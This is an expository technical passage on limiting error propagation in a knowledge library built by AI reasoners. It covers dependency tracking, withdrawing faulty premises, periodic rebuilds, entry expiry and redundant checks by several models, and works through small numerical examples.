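An affected entry is less likely to be missed if more than one path connects it to the mistake. With 2% of edges missing, the chance that a chain of six edges is broken is 11.4%, but the chance that two separate chains of that length are both broken is 1.3%. This is another reason to keep the reading log, since its candidate links can bring up an entry for checking when a reasoner failed to report the source.

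### Errors that complete records would not contain

Even a perfect set of dependency edges is no help until someone discovers a mistake. Ought worries about failures in which every worker acts sensibly on what it can see, but the whole computation goes wrong because no worker sees enough of it. It proposes letting a worker request a map of the entire computation and assign others to examine the parts. Ought recognises that this may be circular, because examining a large computation in small pieces could require the same ability that the workers lacked originally.

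Concepts also influence which questions people ask. While P1 was in the example store, reviewers might have searched only for trials with over 100 participants and missed a small, careful trial that found drug D to be harmful. Withdrawing P1 removes C1, but it does not add the missing trial or prompt anyone to look for it.

The library can record some of these choices. In Ought's scheme, a worker can first ask what approach to take to a problem and then have others carry it out. If the library stored "search only for trials with over 100 participants" as an entry that rests on P1, the withdrawal would extend to the search plan and the conclusions drawn from it. This works only for deliberate choices, and a reviewer who has come to think of small trials as worthless may not notice making a choice.

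Two supports can also share a source without anyone knowing. P4 is supposed to be independent of trial T, but suppose the registry included T's patients, whose blood pressure T's staff had measured with a faulty device. If the store withdraws P3 because of the device, C2 will stay in through P4, which contains some of the same bad readings. If P3 and P4 each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when every error comes from the shared device. Adding an entry for the underlying dataset, with edges to both studies, would fix this once someone found the overlap.

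Finally, if a clinic has already prescribed drug D based on C3, the library can only record this so that someone can contact the clinic. Many readers act without leaving such a record.

### Alternatives to tracking

Some of these gaps require methods that do not depend on edges. The simplest is to rebuild the whole library at regular intervals. In the example, each rebuild would take at least 50 million tokens, as much as rechecking the dependents of about 320 ordinary entries or two and a half core concepts. Rebuilding from the premises can remove influence that no edge records, but an unnoticed false premise will produce the same false conclusions again. An annual rebuild would also leave errors in place for six months on average. If 1% of newly written entries contain a mistake, rebuilding 10,000 entries would introduce about 100 new mistakes.

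Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, use a small example to calculate the penalty for discarding sound work. An agent's plan covers an implementation, an audit, and a joint release that needs both. The implementation and the audit each have an independent 50% chance of being complete. The penalty is 1/4 for a wrong belief about either and 1/2 for a wrong belief about the release. The agent then receives notice that the audit is invalid. The expected penalty is 1/4 if it keeps the old plan, 1/8 if it resets everything, and zero if it corrects only the audit and the release. Resetting everything carries a penalty because half the time the agent repeats an implementation it already finished.

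Zhang proposes deciding case by case whether to use targeted withdrawal or rebuild. Rebuilding is more likely to be worthwhile when provenance records are incomplete, the affected material has been condensed into summaries, or the contradiction is severe. Zhang recommends comparing this policy with always withdrawing locally and always rebuilding, by measuring how many outdated claims survive, how much sound work remains, and the time and total resources that recovery takes.

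Expiry dates spread the work out. If every entry lapses after a year unless someone rechecks it, the library needs about 27 checks a day, or the same 50 million tokens a year. Ought's idea of repeatedly looping through all the workspaces is similar. Expiry suits facts that change, such as current treatment guidelines, better than mathematical theorems.

Expiry is slow to remove an error that has spread. Suppose someone rechecks C1 against P1 the day before P1 lapses, and nobody renews P1. C1 won't lapse for almost another year, and just before it does, someone can use it to renew C2. An entry six edges from P1 could stay in use for nearly six years after P1 lapsed. The library can prevent this by making each conclusion lapse no later than the support it needs, but that requires dependency edges.

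The most efficient addition is probably to have several reasoners check a small core of entries. Having three reasoners check each of the 100 entries with the most dependents would take 1.5 million tokens. If each reasoner misses a mistake 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of the three will miss it only 2.8% of the time. Three copies of the same model may miss the same mistakes, which could keep the figure close to 10%, so it would be better to use different models and give some of them the original evidence instead of the library's summary.

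One round of these checks is worth the work if it has at least a one in 13 chance of preventing the withdrawal of a core concept with 4,000 dependents. Checks are most useful before others have built on a concept. In the random library with five edges per entry, a mistake has on average fewer than one dependent by the time the library has grown by 10%, and 31 by the time it has doubled. It won't yet be clear which new entries will become important, but checkers can give priority to definitions and general methods, which later authors are likely to reuse.
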